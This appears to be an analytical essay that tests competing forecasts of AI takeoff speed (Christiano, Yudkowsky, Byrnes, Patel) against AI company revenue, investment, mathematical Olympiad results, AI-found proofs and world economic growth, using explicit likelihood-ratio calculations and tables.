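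To raise world growth to 9% or 19% a year, AI would have to contribute many times more than it does today. Suppose AI now adds 0.2 percentage points a year to world growth, which is generous given Furman's estimate for the United States. To raise growth from 3% to 9%, it would have to add 6 points, or 30 times as much. To raise growth to 19%, it would have to add 16 points, or 80 times as much. If AI's contribution doubled every year, growth would reach 9% in about five years and 19% in a little over six. If it tripled every year, growth would reach 9% in about three years and 19% in about four. Anthropic's revenue has more than tripled every year since 2023, but OpenAI's was no higher at the end of November than at the end of September.

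## What the boom says about the argument

World growth of about 3% a year does little to settle the dispute between Christiano and his critics, because both sides expected output to look ordinary until fairly close to takeoff. AI revenue is more useful evidence, since they disagree about how much money weaker systems will ever make. In a 2023 online discussion with Byrnes and others, Christiano proposed a rule for interpreting this evidence.

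### Christiano's rule

The rule compares two forecasts of the most that general AI systems will earn in a year before growth becomes explosive. On the slow view, this peak will be tens of trillions of dollars, so that automating the whole economy continues an existing trend. On the fast view it will be lower, but supporters rarely say by how much. Christiano therefore supposed that it could be anywhere from $10 million, which ten people in a basement might earn, to $10 trillion, just short of the slow view. He treated the six tenfold steps in that range as equally likely, so each has a one in six chance of containing the peak.

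Whenever AI revenue passes a level without a takeoff, that rules out the part of the fast view's forecast below that level. Revenue of $1 billion a year is two of the six steps up the range, so two thirds of the fast view's forecast remains. Under the slow view, AI would get that far anyway, so the evidence favours the slow view by a factor of 1 ÷ (2/3), or 3/2. Revenue of $100 billion is four steps up and favours it by a factor of 3. In general, the factor is log(top ÷ bottom) ÷ log(top ÷ current revenue), where "top" and "bottom" are the ends of the range.

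Under this rule, no revenue figure can be evidence for the fast view. Christiano accepted this and compared it to a disagreement about when the world will end. Suppose Alice says it will end on 31 December and Bob says it will end on a random day this year. If the world still exists at the end of June, Bob's view has lost half its probability, and more waiting can't restore any of it.

Christiano guessed that general AI systems would earn about $1 billion in 2023 and $10 billion a year within two or three years, if not sooner. He also thought that existing technology could earn $10 billion to $100 billion a year without further progress. Revenue rose rather faster than he guessed, with OpenAI and Anthropic together reaching about $30 billion annualised by the end of 2025.

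### The calculation in late 2026

Anthropic's annualised third-quarter revenue is $68 billion and OpenAI's annualised revenue is about $50 billion, for a total of about $118 billion. That total covers 4.07 of the six steps, leaving 1.93, so the evidence favours the slow view by a factor of about 3.1.

The exact revenue figure hardly matters, and the range matters much more. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) puts Anthropic's annualised revenue at about $81 billion at the end of October, and using that figure raises the factor only to 3.2.

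| Range for AI's peak yearly revenue on the fast view | Factor at $118 billion | Factor at $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million to $10 trillion | 3.1 | 6 |
| $10 million to $100 trillion | 2.4 | 3.5 |
| $1 billion to $10 trillion | 2.1 | 4 |
| $1 billion to $100 trillion | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| $10 million to $1 trillion | 5.4 | fast view ruled out |

Christiano offered $100 trillion as a more generous upper limit for the range, because he agreed that the fast view is not strictly wrong until AI's impact is about that large. Starting the range at $1 billion leaves out what AI had already earned by 2023, so the third row shows the effect of the boom alone. The boom has roughly doubled the odds in favour of the slow view.

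The result also depends heavily on counting in tenfold steps. If the fast view's forecast were spread evenly in dollars between zero and $10 trillion, revenue of $118 billion would rule out about 1% of the range and favour the slow view by a factor of 1.01. Tenfold steps make sense when people are unsure whether the answer is in the millions or the trillions, but someone with a more definite opinion need not accept them.

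Christiano thought spending might be a better measure than revenue, because revenue depends on unimportant questions of accounting. For example, if Google answers a search with its own model, nobody pays for the model separately, but if a rival buys the same answers from OpenAI, they count as AI revenue. Both cases require spending on chips and electricity. He also expected large technology companies to reinvest much of what their AI produces, and that output might never appear as sales.

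Anthropic and OpenAI together spent about $38.5 billion in the third quarter, or $154 billion a year, which gives a factor of 3.3. Five large technology companies are set to invest more than $800 billion this year, which gives a factor of about 5.5. But that investment is based on what the companies expect AI to earn, and they may be wrong.

Anthropic's spending commitments of about $900 billion are even less suitable, because they stretch over many years and the formula needs yearly amounts.

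The revenue growth that supports the slow view under Christiano's rule would, if it continued, lead to a fast takeoff by his doubling test. The two companies' combined annualised revenue was about $2 billion in 2023, $7 billion in 2024 and $30 billion in 2025, so it has recently been roughly quadrupling every year. In the toy economy from the first section, an AI sector that grows fourfold a year produces a fast takeoff. The rule depends on how much AI earns before takeoff, while the test also depends on how quickly its earnings reach that level.

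If AI revenue kept growing fourfold a year, it would go from $118 billion to $10 trillion in a little over three years. Christiano expected growth to slow before then, and it may be slowing now. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue at the end of November was 20% less than the company had hoped. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) adds that the company is pointing to its advertising and cybersecurity businesses. If revenue only doubled each year, a slow takeoff would be more likely by Christiano's test, because AI would have longer to affect ordinary firms. If revenue stopped growing, that would support critics who expect today's systems to plateau.

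### Byrnes's objection

Byrnes replied that the revenue of language models shouldn't count against his view, because his view doesn't forecast it. He does not regard language models as early versions of AGI. Physicists don't use the law of conservation of energy to predict how quickly tritium decays, and they don't lose confidence in the law when someone measures the decay. If Byrnes had to forecast the revenue of language models, he would look at what they can do and how large their markets are. He complained that Christiano had attributed to him a forecast he had not made, spread evenly from $10 million to $10 trillion.

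Byrnes also thought that the early part of the range provided little evidence about Christiano's controversial forecast that AI would go on to transform a $100 trillion economy. It was always fairly obvious that AI could earn more than $1 billion without being close to AGI. The translation industry was supposedly worth about $60 billion a year, and tourists had used a poor online translator in the 1990s.

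Christiano answered that anyone who expects a fast takeoff is also making a forecast about weaker systems. If language models transform the world before AGI arrives, the takeoff is slow, however AGI eventually works. Byrnes must therefore expect language models to stop short of that, and Christiano asked him where, and why an impact of $1 trillion should be possible but one of $10 trillion impossible. He allowed one exception, for people who expect AGI very soon for reasons unrelated to language models. They can argue that language models won't have time to earn much first.

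Byrnes suggested that they might end up about as important as the internet, the car or the printing press. That would be enormous by ordinary standards, but he thought it would not change how people should prepare for AGI.

Christiano is right that Byrnes has to put the plateau somewhere, but Byrnes can put it high enough that revenue so far barely counts against his view. Suppose he gives a 10% chance to a plateau below $100 billion a year, 30% to one between $100 billion and $1 trillion, and 60% to one between $1 trillion and $10 trillion. Revenue of $118 billion then favours the slow view by a factor of only about 1.14, instead of 3.1. Revenue of $1 trillion would favour it by a factor of 1.7, and revenue above $10 trillion would show that he was wrong about takeoff. Most of the evidence that could test his view is still to come, though at recent growth rates it would arrive within a few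 years.

Christiano's better evidence in this exchange was what the models could do. He did not think it had been obvious that a system trained to imitate people could handle customer support or help programmers. By 2023 he put the probability that larger versions of existing systems would soon transform the world at 50%, up from 25%. Byrnes agreed that people surprised by language models should change their minds, but he did not see what the revenue figure added. A reply to his 2025 essay estimated that heavy investment was about two-to-one evidence for a slower takeoff, close to the boom's factor of 2.1 in the table.

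### The Olympiad forecast

Christiano and Yudkowsky could agree on only one clear test of their views before takeoff. In 2021 they estimated the probability that an AI would win a gold medal by the end of 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest of very hard problems for school pupils. Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Christiano first said the feat was significantly more than five years away, and soon settled on less than 4%.

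Christiano's final forecast, in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), was 8% for a gold medal and 4% for solving the hardest problem. He had looked at recent IMO papers and found that solving four of the six problems is sometimes enough for gold. The official comparison is therefore Yudkowsky's 16% against Christiano's 8%.

Christiano also wrote in advance that if he lost, he would raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, and his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%. Because Yudkowsky had thought the event twice as likely, his credibility relative to Christiano's would double. Christiano cautioned that few people had invested in theorem proving and that it mattered little to the economy, so a surprise there would not show that progress jumps in crowded and lucrative fields.

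In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six International Mathematical Olympiad problems. According to the company's announcement, quoted in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, three former medallists graded each proof and gave the model 35 out of 42 points. The researcher who made the announcement had forecast in 2021 that AI would score 30% on an easier set of competition problems by July 2025, and had thought everyone else was too optimistic.

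Google DeepMind also reached gold standard. The programmer Simon Willison points out how much had changed in a year. In 2024 DeepMind's systems solved four problems and reached silver standard, but people had to translate the problems into formal language first, and some solutions took up to three days. In 2025 a single model read the problems as written and finished within the official time limit.

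Before he conceded, Christiano wrote on the page of the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that progress in mathematics was near the 90th percentile of what he had expected. He blamed his very low initial estimates on a tendency to overestimate how hard problems are in one's own field.

The gold medal was less of a jump than the forecasts suggested. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* notes that Google's Deep Think had solved a medium-hard problem from the American olympiad two months earlier, and that the hardest problem of 2025 went unsolved. Going from silver one year to gold the next looks fairly smooth to anyone who was following the field. The gold still surprised Christiano, who argues that people who follow the right trends should see such results coming.

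In February 2022 Christiano gave a hard takeoff a 30% chance. The Olympiad result raises that to 50%, and the revenue factor of 3.1 then lowers it to about 24%. With a factor of 1.14, as in the example for Byrnes, it falls only to about 47%. These percentages are rough because the calculation treats the updates as independent and takes "hard" and "fast" to mean the same thing. Under Christiano's own rules, the Olympiad medal and a hundred billion dollars of revenue are evidence of similar strength.

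### Great mathematics in an ordinary economy

The gap between AI's effect on mathematics and its effect on the economy has since grown much wider. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a claim about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which concerns prime numbers, had been open since 1859. The community behind Lean, a language for writing proofs that computers can check, certified the proof the next day. World economic growth meanwhile stayed near its usual 3%.

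This is close to what Yudkowsky had described, with astonishing results in the laboratory and ordinary growth outside it. In 2021 he said he was more optimistic than Christiano about amazing but unprofitable demonstrations in theorem proving. But Christiano said in the same discussion that an Olympiad gold could come well before any massive economic impact, and that only the date would surprise him.

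Mathematical research is a much smaller part of the economy than software, so even an unlimited supply of free proofs would add almost nothing to output until someone found a use for them. Mathematics is also unusually easy for AI to practise, because a computer can check every step of a formal proof.

But Christiano's excuse about neglected fields is weaker than it was in 2022. The leading companies now work hard on mathematics, and DeepMind won its Olympiad gold with one general model instead of the specialized systems it used the year before. If the same models can settle famous conjectures and still need supervision on a short research article, usefulness does not follow intelligence as closely as his argument assumes.

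The proofs are also a better test of Byrnes's view than revenue is. In 2023 he expected language models to be very good at recombining ideas from their training text but poor at inventing new ones and repeatedly building on them, so they would assist clever people without replacing them. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, said that OpenAI's proof introduces a completely new construction. Byrnes could reply that a proof checker keeps the model on track, and that most work has no equivalent. He could also note that Alpöge guided Claude's approach, at least until near the end. But the results look much more like invention than he had led people to expect.

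### Patel's gap

Patel drew a similar contrast between revenue and wages. In his December 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he wrote that knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, about 10,000 times AI companies' revenue. He took this gap as a measure of how far the models fell short of human workers.

The gap between knowledge workers' wages and AI revenue was already smaller than four orders of magnitude. If knowledge workers earn $30 trillion a year, their wages were 1,000 times the $30 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic were then earning, a gap of three orders of magnitude. Four orders would require wages of $300 trillion, more than twice the world's output. With revenue at $118 billion, wages are now about 250 times revenue, or 2.4 orders of magnitude. The ratio would be 85 if wages were $10 trillion and about 420 if they were $50 trillion.

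The ratio also overstates how far the models have to go, because AI companies would charge less than the workers they replaced were paid. In the earlier invoice-clerk example, the AI service cost a fifth of the clerks' pay. At that price, AI that did all knowledge work would bring in $6 trillion a year, about 50 times current revenue. If competition pushed prices even lower, AI could do most of the work and still bring in far less than the wages for it.

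Patel forecast revenue of hundreds of billions of dollars a year by 2030, assuming that the models would need further advances to earn trillions. This looked cautious but reasonable when he made it. Revenue has since roughly quadrupled in a year, and for it to be between $200 billion and $1 trillion at the end of 2030, growth would have to slow sharply, to between 14% and 71% a year. The autumn's figures may be the beginning of that slowdown.

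He also admitted that his standards had changed. If he had seen Google's Gemini 3 model in 2020, he would have been certain that it could automate half of all knowledge work. Because AI companies were not earning trillions, he concluded that his idea of intelligence had been too narrow. In his view, models have become impressive at the rate predicted by people who expect AGI soon, but useful at the slower rate predicted by sceptics. The proofs of 2026 fit the claim about impressiveness very well, but the claim about usefulness is harder to maintain when the industry's revenue has grown fourfold in a year.

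### Predicted, allowed or excluded

The strongest evidence for a forecast is an event that it predicted and that was unlikely under rival forecasts. Few of the events since 2021 are of that kind.

| What has happened | Christiano | Yudkowsky | Byrnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI revenue above $100 billion a year | predicted | allowed | allowed |
| Investment of hundreds of billions a year | predicted | allowed | allowed |
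| World growth still about 3% | allowed | predicted | allowed |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | thought unlikely (8%) | thought less unlikely (at least 16%) | gave no forecast |
| Famous conjectures proved while growth is ordinary | allowed | fits his account | counts against his view of language models |

Christiano's most successful predictions were that AI revenue and investment would become enormous. Yudkowsky had only said that he could imagine an AI industry worth $100 billion. This favors Christiano over Yudkowsky, but not over everyone who expects a rapid takeoff. The scenario *AI 2027* also included fast-growing revenue, and a later check found the leading companies at about 80% of its forecast.

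Ordinary growth is weak evidence for Yudkowsky's view, because Christiano also expected it at this stage. Some people who expect a fast takeoff add that the debate was always about what happens once AI can do AI research by itself, so the years before that provide little evidence for either side.

The events that one side actually ruled out have not happened. Christiano said it would be crazy for someone to spend $1 billion and then earn $100 billion a year from it. Anthropic, the nearest case, raised $141 billion along the way. Yudkowsky named three things he thought would happen in Christiano's world but not in his own: ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year, $10 trillion spent on training a single model, and world output doubling in four years before the world ends. Christiano said the first was not his view and expected the second only after people had faced the main danger from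 AI.

He was happy to bet on the doubling. He proposed that Yudkowsky should win if, for example, output grew 50% in one year after growing less than 10% the year before. They never agreed on terms, partly because Yudkowsky could collect only when the end of the world already looked close.
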